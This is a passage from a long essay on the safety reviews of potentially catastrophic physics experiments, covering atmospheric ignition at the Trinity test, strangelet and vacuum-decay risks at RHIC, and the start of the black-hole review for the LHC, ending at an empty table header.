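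No comparable evidence exists for Stimson, Roosevelt or Truman, and Ellsberg may well be right about them. In an interview with The Real News Network, he argued that officials repeatedly made decisions about the bomb in secret and without the warnings that scientists could have given them. His best examples, though, are a report and a petition against using the bomb on Japan, neither of which reached Truman. They dealt with an arms race and the morality of bombing cities, not atmospheric ignition.

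The physicists had a good reason for not briefing a president. They believed that ignition was impossible, so they were not knowingly risking anyone's life, and presidents are not briefed on every hazard that is ruled out. Serber wrote that somebody had to answer the question of ignition, but that it stayed open "only for a few hours." Bethe told Horgan that during the test he was thinking about whether the initiator, a small part he had helped design to start the chain reaction, would fail. It never occurred to him that the air might burn.

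But the defence holds only if the physicists had good reason to be certain, and the only people who could judge that were working on the bomb. Nobody with the authority to stop the test had an independent opinion. The physicists turned out to be right, but in July 1945 the government would have had to take their word for it.

### Fermi's bet and Conant's notes

On the night before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves recalled being "a bit annoyed", according to a passage from Garrett Graff's 2025 oral history of the bomb, reprinted on Slashdot. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe ignition was possible and wanted to relieve the tension. Wellerstein also treats the offer as a joke, which seems right because a bet on the destruction of the world could never have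 been paid.

In a second story, Fermi supposedly remarked that it would be a miracle if the atmosphere ignited, and that he reckoned "the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent." The blog Future and Cosmos (2018) quotes the remark from Ellsberg's book, where it is already second-hand. Ellsberg takes it seriously. He told The Real News Network that Fermi had repeatedly checked the calculations and worried that everyone had missed some effect in an event without precedent. Ellsberg called the decision to go ahead "outrageous" in view of that fear.

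Ellsberg is right that the theorists might have left something out. Three of them conceded this in 1946, and Fermi, a great experimenter, would have understood it better than most. But it is very hard to believe that Fermi's considered opinion put the chance of ignition at ten per cent. The figure comes from a single quip about miracles, reported at second hand, and Fermi was taking bets that night on whether the test would destroy the world. Bethe, who knew him, remembered no such doubt, and in June Fermi had joined the panel that saw no alternative to using the bomb on Japan.

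Jason Matheny later repeated the ten per cent figure in a comment published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which he directed at the time, cautioning that it came from "one account". He added that physicists showed ignition to be impossible only after the test, and urged people to assess the risks of new technologies beforehand. The advice is sound, but his history is wrong, because physicists did their first calculations during the war and only the report that outsiders can now read came after Trinity.

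Conant's notes are better evidence of what people at the test were thinking, because he wrote about his own reactions. According to the text on Restricted Data, he, Bush and Groves went to the base camp, ten miles from the bomb, where the mood was a little tense. Conant expected a quick, bright flash. Instead, white light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds, and his instant thought was that "something had gone wrong" and the atmosphere had caught fire. He wrote that people had once discussed this possibility and had joked about it a few minutes before.

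Conant was a chemist and an administrator, so his fright is little evidence about the physics. It does show that he was less sure than Bethe that the test could not ignite the atmosphere. As a senior official, he knew the experts had ruled this out, but for a few seconds he still believed it was happening.

### What the United States asked of Britain

Apart from the United States, only Britain had a formal say over the bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that their countries would not use the weapon against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without mutual consent. On 4 July 1945, at a Washington meeting of the committee that oversaw the partnership, Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

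The Quebec Agreement required Britain's consent before the bomb was used against anyone, but this did not cover a test in the New Mexico desert. When the Americans asked for that consent in July, they do not seem to have raised ignition. British physicists at Los Alamos, some of them in Bethe's division, were well placed to hear about the problem and to find a mistake if there was one. But they were there to help build the bomb, and had no authority to accept a risk on behalf of the British public or anyone else.

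The United States asked no other nation to accept the risk. Eight days after the test, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By Ellsberg's account, a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck had concluded that the Americans should hold no test without Russian participation. They wanted to prevent an arms race and make the Soviet Union a partner, and their reasons were unrelated to atmospheric ignition. Groves held up their recommendations, and Truman never saw them. If he had followed them, a second government would at least have known about the explosion in advance.

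### Hitler and the burning Earth

Some of Ellsberg's admirers contrast the United States with Germany. The Real News Network introduces his interview by saying that Hitler ended the German bomb programme when told that it could end life on Earth, while the Americans were willing to take the chance. The claim about Hitler comes from *Inside the Third Reich* (1970) by Albert Speer, his armaments minister.

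Speer wrote that in 1942 he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. He told Hitler, who was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Hitler sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

Even on Speer's account, Germany's decision against building a bomb was not a decision to refuse the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Ellsberg says only that the fear was "a factor", and that Speer also told Hitler a bomb would take longer than the three years in which Hitler wanted to win the war. Ball thinks the delay was decisive. The German scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the outcome, and Germany put its money and effort into the V-2 rocket. It never got near a test, so nobody there had to decide whether to risk igniting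 the atmosphere.

The two countries were worried about slightly different things. Speer had asked about fission, which cannot spread through air, whereas Teller had asked about the fusion of nitrogen. If Heisenberg was vague, he may not have known the answer, or Speer may not have understood the problem. Heisenberg probably wasn't making a noble attempt to put Hitler off. After the war some German physicists, above all Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, suggested that they had not wanted to build a bomb, but Restricted Data notes that very few historians believe them.

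Speer's story does support the narrower point that a political leader with little grasp of the science heard that a weapon might destroy the planet and disliked the idea. Nobody knows what Roosevelt or Truman would have said if told the same.

### After Germany's surrender

Compton and Oppenheimer had pressed ahead in 1942 because they feared a German bomb, but that reason no longer held by the time of the test. According to Ellsberg, British intelligence had concluded by autumn 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told the physicist Joseph Rotblat so at Los Alamos. Rotblat, who had joined only to deter Hitler, asked to leave. Security officers threatened to have him deported if he told his colleagues why. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before Trinity.

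If the acceptable risk depends on what one gains by taking it, someone should have reconsidered it when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but there is no sign that anyone did. Years later, Wilson, one of the physicists, cried on the telephone with Ellsberg because he had not quit. The war against Japan was a new reason to continue. Richard Rhodes writes in his introduction to Serber's book that Truman's military advisers expected an invasion to kill tens of thousands of Americans and hundreds of thousands of Japanese. Ellsberg replies that the Japanese were already seeking peace terms.

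Germany's surrender made no difference to the ignition question for anyone who shared Bethe's certainty that the air couldn't burn. It also made no difference under Compton's rule, which took no account of the bomb's benefits. It mattered only to someone who thought that a real risk remained and that beating Hitler was worth that risk.

Ellsberg argues that the Americans could have developed the bomb without testing it. But cancelling Trinity would only have delayed the risk of igniting the atmosphere by three weeks, until the uranium bomb exploded over Hiroshima. Los Alamos was so confident of that design that it sent the bomb to the Pacific untested.

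### Teller's letter and Bridgman's question

The subject came into the open after the war, and the people who knew most about it disagreed over whether Trinity had carried any risk. In a letter to Fermi in October 1945, Teller placed the real danger of the hydrogen bomb "in human behavior," but he also remarked that the risks had been greater at Trinity. This was a written admission that the physicists had taken a risk, however small, and it came from the man who had first raised the problem and then worked on the solution. Bethe always denied that there had been any risk. Teller's letter survives in War Department files on the bomb, so a government office did eventually hold such an admission, but only months after the test, when it could no longer affect the decision.

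Congress learned about the ignition concern from newspapers. Late in 1945 Senator Richard Russell told Groves that, according to the papers, some scientists thought a large number of atomic bombs might turn the world into a new star. Groves answered brusquely, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2019). Bethe was gentler when he testified to the Senate's atomic energy committee. Time reported him saying it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In later interviews he was less cautious and called the idea "absolute nonsense".

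In a letter written before the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, Bridgman objected without claiming to have found an error. He argued that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory.

Wellerstein can't tell whether Bridgman's views changed anything once they reached Groves, though he wonders if they prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their calculation that summer. Bethe's article in the *Bulletin* dealt with the physics, and for the first time people outside the project could read the argument before a bomb went off. Bridgman had also asked what would justify the risk. Bethe said little about this, presumably because he saw no risk to justify. In July the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini, the second under water.

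## The safety review of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

The question of whether an accelerator could cause a planetary disaster came up before RHIC. In the 1970s physicists at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California joined two older accelerators into a machine called the Bevalac, which fired atomic nuclei into fixed targets. They hoped to squeeze nuclear matter to three or four times its normal density, and nobody knew how it would behave at that density. In 1974 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that matter this dense might settle into an abnormal state, perhaps one more stable than ordinary nuclei. At a conference that year someone asked what would happen if this matter could also grow by absorbing whatever it touched.

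Kapusta (2008), who was a graduate student at Berkeley at the time, tells the story in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Physicists joked that a lump of the new matter would drop to the floor of the experimental hall, where they could weigh it. But anything so dense would fall through the floor and sink to the centre of the Earth. Simple estimates suggested that it could consume the planet in seconds.

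### A day and a half at Berkeley

The Bevalac had been running for about three years when Bernard Harvey, the associate director of the laboratory's nuclear science division, decided that the question should be answered. He recruited a committee, which met in January 1978 and agreed unanimously after a day and a half that the machine would not make the dangerous matter.

In a one-page argument, the committee reasoned that the new matter could grow only if it were more stable than any known nuclear matter and also electrically neutral, because a positively charged lump would repel other nuclei. The members thought this combination very unlikely. Cosmic rays with similar energies had also struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The committee saw no need for special precautions, and the laboratory later upgraded the Bevalac to accelerate uranium.

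The Moon argument worked well for the Bevalac because a beam hitting a fixed target is much like a cosmic ray hitting lunar rock. In both cases, a new lump of matter would fly onwards at a similar speed. RHIC's two beams met head-on, and this difference caused most of the difficulty in the 1999 safety review.

The review was very informal. Harvey commissioned it, sat on the committee and received its findings. Lee, whose theory had prompted the concern, was also a member. The paper is dated May 1979, sixteen months after the meeting, and hardly anyone saw it. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one, and he got it from a colleague. In 1993 two physicists mentioned in *Physics Today* that the meetings had taken place "behind closed doors". The FBI then put both on a watch list because it feared that the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs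 to scientists, might target them.

### The letters of 1999 and the panel

In March 1999 *Scientific American* described how RHIC would recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. Walter Wagner, who later went to court to stop the collider, wrote in to ask about black holes. His calculations indicated that the machine was too weak to make one, but he said they might be wrong. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Held 1999) reproduced the letters and Wilczek's reply on a physics mailing list. Wilczek wrote that scientists had to take such possibilities very seriously, as Fermi and others had done with the possibility of igniting the atmosphere. He then raised strangelets himself, calling them a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" and "not aggressive". Strangelets became the reviewers' main concern, and it was one of the reviewers who had raised them, as Teller had raised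 atmospheric ignition in 1942.

On 18 July the *Sunday Times* published its story, with an editorial accusing scientists of acting first and asking questions later. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reports that Brookhaven received letters, calls and emails from India, Pakistan, Australia and Europe. A reporter for an online news service asked the laboratory, apparently in earnest, whether RHIC had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane.

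John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, issued a statement the next day. He wrote that responsible scientists had examined the issue and concluded that there was "no chance" of disaster. He also announced that he had asked a panel of experts to gather the arguments about the safety of each scenario into one report. Michael Parks, a father of two who had been writing to the laboratory, asked why it needed a report if there was no chance. In answer, Marburger told *Newsday* that he wanted a white paper explaining why the wilder speculation was not credible. He had therefore announced the conclusion before the panel began writing, although its members did go on to make new calculations.

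Marburger chose four physicists who knew the subject because they worked in it:

- Robert Jaffe, the chair, directed the Center for Theoretical Physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had helped to develop the theory of strangelets.
- Jack Sandweiss of Yale had led a search for strangelets at Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS).
- Wit Busza was an experimenter at MIT.
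- Frank Wilczek had already given his opinion in *Scientific American*.

In July, before the panel reported, Jaffe told *Newsday* that the idea of a catastrophe was "preposterous". All four panel members held research grants from the US Department of Energy, which paid for RHIC, and they acknowledged the grants in footnotes on the first page of their report.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that the members were not disinterested, because they had strong motives to see the experiments go ahead. Kapusta replies that, as far as he knows, the two experimenters had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He adds that physicists relish challenging one another's calculations. This is a good answer to the charge that the four thought alike out of habit, but it doesn't address Posner's objection,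 because people who have never worked together can still all want the same machine to run.

### Black holes and vacuum decay

The panel dealt with black holes in a few lines. An object becomes a black hole when the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches 1, where *M* is its mass, *R* its radius, *G* the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a collision ended up in a region a hundredth of a femtometre across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton), and estimated the ratio at 10⁻²².

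The review's own inputs give a ratio of about 10⁻³³. The error, which remained in the revised report, was harmless because it greatly overstated the strength of gravity and the ratio was still far too small to matter. But it is a real case of argument failure in a safety calculation that four very able physicists had signed.

The panel needed a different approach to vacuum decay. Physicists think empty space has a structure and might exist in more than one phase, as water can be liquid or ice. If the present phase is only metastable, meaning that it lasts until something disturbs it strongly enough, a violent collision might tip it into a phase of lower energy. Theory strongly suggested that RHIC was far too weak to cause this, but the panel admitted that theory alone could not give a compelling bound on the risk, because physicists knew much less about the forces that matter at higher energies.

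The cosmic-ray record settled this question. The bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that the panel took from Hut and Rees's count applies to collisions between iron nuclei, but RHIC was going to collide gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer in cosmic rays. Because a collision needs two nuclei, gold collisions are rarer by that factor squared, or 10¹⁰, which raises the bound to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had measured how much gold there is among cosmic rays of such high energy, so the panel extrapolated from lower energies. If gold were ten thousand times rarer than the panel assumed, the bound would still be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

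### What a dangerous strangelet would need

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into these lighter kinds. The reverse can happen in very dense matter, because no two quarks can occupy the same state. Crowding pushes up and down quarks into high energy levels, until turning some of them into strange quarks lowers the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting strange matter might have lower energy than ordinary matter even with no pressure on it. Ordinary nuclei would still survive, because changing just one or two quarks raises the energy, and many would have to change at the same moment to lower it.

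A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and attract the next nucleus. The bigger it grew, the faster it would capture electrons, so growth would be exponential. *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (Calogero, 2001) describes the likely end as a sphere with roughly the mass of the Earth and a radius of about a hundred metres. In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues listed several ways the growth might stop, but they did not know enough to rely on any of them.

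They argued that RHIC would be dangerous only if four things were all true:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure. They judged this unlikely but not impossible. Searches among the stars, in ordinary matter and at accelerators had found none.
2. Very small strangelets last long enough to come to rest and react. Two gold nuclei contain about 400 protons and neutrons between them, so a collision could make only a small lump. Small lumps lose stability at their surfaces, as light nuclei do.
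3. The stable form is negatively charged. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would make a neutral lump. Since strange quarks are heavier, there should be slightly fewer of them, which makes the charge positive. A positive strangelet would surround itself with electrons and become a strange but harmless kind of atom.
4. A collision between heavy nuclei can make one. A strangelet is cold and dense and the debris of a collision is extremely hot. The panel repeated a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

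For the last of these, the panel could use measurements from the AGS. Each extra proton or neutron in a clump formed in such a collision makes the clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it about five times rarer. A strangelet with a mass of 20 units and a single negative charge would contain 22 strange quarks and, by this estimate, appear once in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over its lifetime, so the probability of it making such a strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

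The number errs on the high side in one respect, because the calculation assumes that the clump, once formed, always turns into strange matter. The calculation also assumes that the model holds, and the chance that a model of nuclear collisions is wrong in some important way is far greater than 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The panel conceded that physicists could only imperfectly predict complicated phenomena from the theory of quarks. It thought that the theory could still be trusted where it showed a safety margin of many orders of magnitude, and that a disaster would require several independent arguments to fail together.

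Calogero, a theorist at the University of Rome, doubted that the arguments were independent. Whether strangelets are stable, what charge they carry and how easily they form all depend on how hundreds of quarks behave together, which nobody could calculate reliably, so one surprise about that behavior might undermine several arguments at once. He also noted a speculative model in which hot quark matter cools by evaporating from its surface and leaves an excess of strange quarks behind. This model gives higher strangelet production rates than the others. The panel answered that experiments at CERN had probably already made such matter without anyone finding a strangelet.

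Every other model the panel knew of predicted that strangelets form more easily at lower energies than RHIC's. If so, the AGS and CERN's heavy-ion beams had been riskier than RHIC would be, and physicists had run both for years without disaster. The panel said that nobody had previously studied the catastrophic possibilities in detail. The earlier machines' record was reassuring but limited, because searches at the AGS had ruled out only rates above about one strangelet in a billion collisions, and RHIC would produce 200 times that many collisions.

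In November 2000, a few months after RHIC started, Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus in Denmark published further support for RHIC's safety. He calculated that strangelets of intermediate size must be positively charged. Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, in *Scientific American*, reported that light strangelets were extremely unstable and heavy ones hard to make.

### The Moon as a natural experiment

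The panel also wanted evidence that did not depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays that strike the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air, which are poor material for making strangelets. The Moon has no atmosphere, and about 1.2% of the atoms in its soil are iron. In the revised report, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second, counting only collisions with at least the energy of an AGS beam. (The October 1999 version gave a rate about 300 times higher, which does not fit its own total.) Over five billion years this comes to about 10²⁸ collisions. The Moon undergoes about as many of these collisions every three seconds as the number of gold collisions RHIC was to produce in ten years.

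If cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon were equivalent to RHIC's, the bound on the probability of a disaster would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. They differ in a way that had not concerned the Berkeley committee. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon, unlike a slow one from RHIC, would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start to grow. The panel therefore had to estimate what fraction would survive on the Moon. It used one in ten million in its first report and effectively one in a million in the revision, which also allowed for strangelets that would break up at RHIC.

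The result also depends on which lunar collisions count as a fair comparison. High-energy cosmic rays are much rarer than low-energy ones, and gold is much rarer than iron.

| Collisions on the Moon that count | Number in five billion years | Bound in October 1999 | Bound in the 2000 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
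| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none | none |

The revised bound for iron at RHIC's energy, for example, counts only a millionth of 2 × 10²² collisions, or 2 × 10¹⁶, as capable of destroying the Moon. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives 10⁻⁵. The panel favoured the bound for iron at AGS energy because it believed that lower energies were more dangerous and that iron was heavy enough.

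In October 1999 Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the two intermediate cases still left "a comfortable margin of error". In one of them, the bound on the probability of destroying the Earth was one in 10,000. Kent wrote that "no sane person would seek to reassure the public" with such a figure, and suspected that the panel had been confused.

In a note he added in 2015, he offered a guess about the confusion. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then in the one-in-10,000 case cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon still exists, so a near-certain disaster is ruled out. But a much less likely disaster could also be unacceptable. If the probability at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and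 the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

### Supernovae and the loopholes

Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, three physicists associated with CERN, had worked on the same problem in the summer of 1999. They pointed out that strangelets would easily break up on the Moon, so they looked for collisions that would leave one almost at rest. These happen in open space when two cosmic rays of similar energy meet head-on.

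Jaffe and colleagues retrace the argument. Gold nuclei with RHIC's energy collide in this way about 10⁻⁵⁸ times per second in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and a typical star forms from the material in some 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of space. If each collision has a probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet, a star would sweep up about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. One would convert the star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits *p* to less than 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the probability that the machine makes a dangerous strangelet in its lifetime.

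That bound assumes a fast explosion. If strange matter consumed stars slowly, there would be no supernova, so for that case Dar's group had to look for the extra light of the dying stars. This gave a weaker bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and Calogero was not convinced by their account of how a star would die slowly.

Dar's group had shown that the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety if strangelets form only in collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Jaffe's panel considered these assumptions contrived and said that the last one had no physical motivation. But there is a possible reason for the assumption about gold. Calogero noted that strangelets might be stable only above, say, 300 units of mass. Two gold nuclei have 394 units between them and two iron nuclei have 112, so no number of iron collisions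 on the Moon could produce one. The panel's best answer was its production argument, that a strangelet of that size would be extremely hard to assemble.

Wagner and Kent challenged the supernova bound by raising the possibility that strangelets live for a limited time, and the panel accepted this point in the revision. A strangelet would come to rest in the material around RHIC in about a ten-millionth of a second, while gas in space takes millions of years to form a star. A strangelet with a lifetime between the two could start to grow on Long Island, but in space it would have decayed harmlessly before a star formed. The panel wrote that in this case the supernova bound "evaporates". It estimated that such a lifetime was near the upper limit of what was plausible.

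The lifetime objection does not affect the Moon argument, because a strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. Both bounds therefore fail only if dangerous strangelets come only from very heavy nuclei, emerge only at rest and have an intermediate lifetime. Few physicists would consider this likely, but nobody had shown it to be impossible, and the panel conceded that under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is valid only if certain assumptions about strangelets are true, and neither group said how confident it was in them.

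### How the revision changed the case

Both groups had also misdescribed what their bounds meant. Dar's group wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their bound allowed, a machine running that long would more likely than not destroy the Earth. In its first report, the Brookhaven panel described the supernova limit as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". But that value was the rate at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, which would be catastrophic.

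After Kent wrote to them, Jaffe and colleagues removed these phrases, and their May 2000 revision no longer mentions a comfortable margin of error. They wrote that they would not try to decide an acceptable upper limit on the probability of a disaster, or weigh that probability against the disaster's severity. In 1999 they had excluded a catastrophe by "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both", but in 2000 they relied on "compelling arguments based on well-established physical laws" and treated the cosmic-ray bounds as secondary.

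The panel's defence of demoting the cosmic-ray bounds is strong but limited. Pessimistic assumptions that defeat those bounds do not make a strangelet any easier to produce, so if basic physics rules out making one at RHIC, it does so whether or not the Moon is a good test. But readers outside physics had been told something else in 1999. That December, the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the word "unlikely", however often one repeats it, "just isn't enough to assuage our fears". They then reassured their readers by quoting the bounds that the panel would soon demote. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) repeated the original conclusion in January.

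### What the Energy Department decided

The Energy Department let the collider start but does not seem to have published its reasons. Kent's "understanding" was that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the October 1999 report, though he cited no document. The revised report appeared in May 2000, and collisions began that summer. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek a new authorisation based on the revision or try to draw the public's attention to it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the original.

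The revision required a different kind of trust, although Brookhaven could have answered that the conclusion had not changed, and most physicists would have agreed. An official with no training in physics can follow the statement that the Moon has survived 10²⁸ similar collisions, but has to take the theory of strange matter on the word of a panel whose members the laboratory had chosen.

There is no sign that the United States consulted any foreign government about the risk, not even that of Japan, whose RIKEN institute contributed to the equipment for studying the spin of protons, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. Calogero took it for granted that if controversy ever led to the laboratory being overruled, the American president, Congress and courts would decide, since the experiment was on American soil and paid for by American taxpayers. He then asked whether it was fair that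 most of the world's people would have no say.

### Two proposals for reform

Calogero had recently led Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He trusted the experts and was not seriously worried about RHIC, but the manner of the review bothered him. In private discussions, many of his colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than about setting out the facts. He wanted laboratories to appoint two teams. A blue team would try to assess the risk objectively, and a red team would genuinely try to prove the experiment dangerous. The blue team could then challenge any far-fetched assumptions in the red team's case, and the decision-makers would hear the debate. Calogero also wanted the review to come before a laboratory had spent so much that cancelling would be painful, whereas Marburger commissioned the RHIC review when the collider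 was nearly complete.

The events of 1999 and 2000 are some evidence for the idea. Dar's group, Kent and Wagner did much of what a red team would have done. Within about a year, they exposed the weakness of the Moon argument, the gap in the supernova bound and the misuse of the word "comfortable". But they worked by correspondence and had no official role, so the laboratory could include their corrections in its paper without reconsidering its decision.

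Posner proposed that Congress create a federal board to review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and nanotechnology, and to forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. This would take the decision away from the people who wanted the machine. Posner knew that the board would still depend on physicists for the physics, and he also urged law schools to train more lawyers who were comfortable with science. Foreigners had no voice in Brookhaven's decision, and they would still have none because the board would be American.

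### Twenty-five years of collisions

The panel assumed that RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years, but the machine operated for twenty-five. Newsday put the total at about 300 trillion collisions, 1,500 times as many. That count includes lighter nuclei, so gold collisions exceeded the panel's figure by a smaller factor. A risk bound calculated by dividing a machine's collisions by nature's weakens in proportion to the number of collisions the machine produces. If all 300 trillion had been gold, the weakest bound in the revised report would have risen from one in 100,000 to more than one in 100. The theoretical estimate of the probability of making a strangelet would have risen from 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³², which is still negligible.

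Theorists had expected the quarks and gluons produced in the collisions to spread out like a gas, but they flowed like a liquid with almost no viscosity. This result is not evidence about whether strange matter is stable, but it supports the panel's own warning about how well physicists could predict the behavior of such complicated matter.

RHIC's last collisions, in February 2026, were between oxygen nuclei. Its successor, the Electron-Ion Collider, will reuse the tunnel and many of the components (CERN Courier, 2026). Engineers will replace one of RHIC's two rings with a ring for electrons.

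## The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

Jaffe's panel dismissed black holes at RHIC in a few lines because gravity between subatomic particles is so weak. By the time CERN reviewed the LHC, theorists had begun to take seriously the idea that gravity might be much stronger at very short distances than anyone had measured, and CERN needed two reviews and a technical paper of about ninety pages to reach the same conclusion about the LHC.

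### Why black holes became a live question

The idea came from theories in which space has extra dimensions too small to notice. If gravity spreads into them and the other forces don't, gravity looks weak from a distance. But once two particles are closer together than the size of the extra dimensions, the pull between them grows much faster than usual. Physicists call the energy at which gravity becomes strong the Planck scale, and normally put it above 10¹⁵ TeV. In these theories it could be as low as one TeV, well within the LHC's range.

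Colliding protons might then make black holes, each with a mass of about 10⁻²³ kilograms. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) quotes a published prediction of up to about one black hole per second. Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, became an informed critic of CERN's safety case.

The LHC Safety Study Group, the outside experts who reported to CERN in 2003, answered that any such black hole would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation, and that smaller ones evaporate faster. A black hole made at the LHC should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, long before it could absorb any matter.

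Nobody had detected Hawking radiation, and Hawking's derivation relied on physics at energies where the theory is known to fail. In 2005 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published a speculative model in which the radiation might not occur. Unruh later called the derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right". According to *The Black Hole Case*, his work still weakened the 2003 argument, and questions from the press and the public led CERN's management to set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group in 2007.

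The group's five members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann of CERN's theory division, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. (*The Black Hole Case* mistakenly places all five at CERN.) CERN never presented them as independent. For black holes, they relied on a study that Mangano had written with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings had helped to predict that colliders could be "black hole factories", and took on the safety question because that prediction had caused so much concern.

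### Supposing the holes did not evaporate

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first explained why they expected such black holes to decay even if Hawking's calculation was flawed. A black hole formed by two quarks has no conserved property that ordinary matter lacks, so it can turn back into ordinary particles, and in quantum mechanics anything that can decay does. They then assumed that the black holes never decayed and examined what they would do.

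The obvious reassurance is that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes in collisions with the Earth. Ellis and colleagues put the Sun's total at a billion programmes, and calculated that the universe completes the equivalent of about 30 trillion every second. These figures treat cosmic rays as protons. If they were all iron nuclei, each would share its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, and the Earth's total would fall to about 2,000 programmes.

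But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light, while one made at the LHC could be moving at less than about 11 kilometres per second, slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that most black holes made at the LHC would still escape, but assumed that some would not.

Most of the black holes should start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way. The Earth would stop a singly charged hole of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun one of well over 100 TeV. Both bodies have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, so dangerous charged holes cannot exist at the LHC's energies.

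A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would collide with about one particle while crossing the entire Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. Neutral holes could therefore have been passing through both all along, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun shows nothing about them.

A charged black hole should lose its charge by creating pairs of particles nearby, through the Schwinger mechanism. For the holes to be both neutral and stable, this mechanism would have to work while Hawking radiation failed, though both rest on much the same quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this, but they could not strictly rule it out.

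They next calculated how fast a neutral hole would grow inside the Earth. At first it would be smaller than an atomic nucleus and would swallow particles one at a time. As it gained mass, its pull would overcome the electrical forces that hold nuclei in place, and eventually whole atoms would flow in from every side. To find the shortest time this growth could take, they treated the Earth's interior as a frictionless fluid and ignored anything that might slow the process.

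The result depended on the total number of dimensions, including the familiar three of space and one of time. If the Planck scale is one TeV, two extra dimensions could be as large as half a millimetre across, while four or more would have to be smaller than an atom. Once a black hole's reach exceeds the size of the extra dimensions, it attracts matter only through ordinary gravity, which is negligible for so small a mass.

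| Total dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
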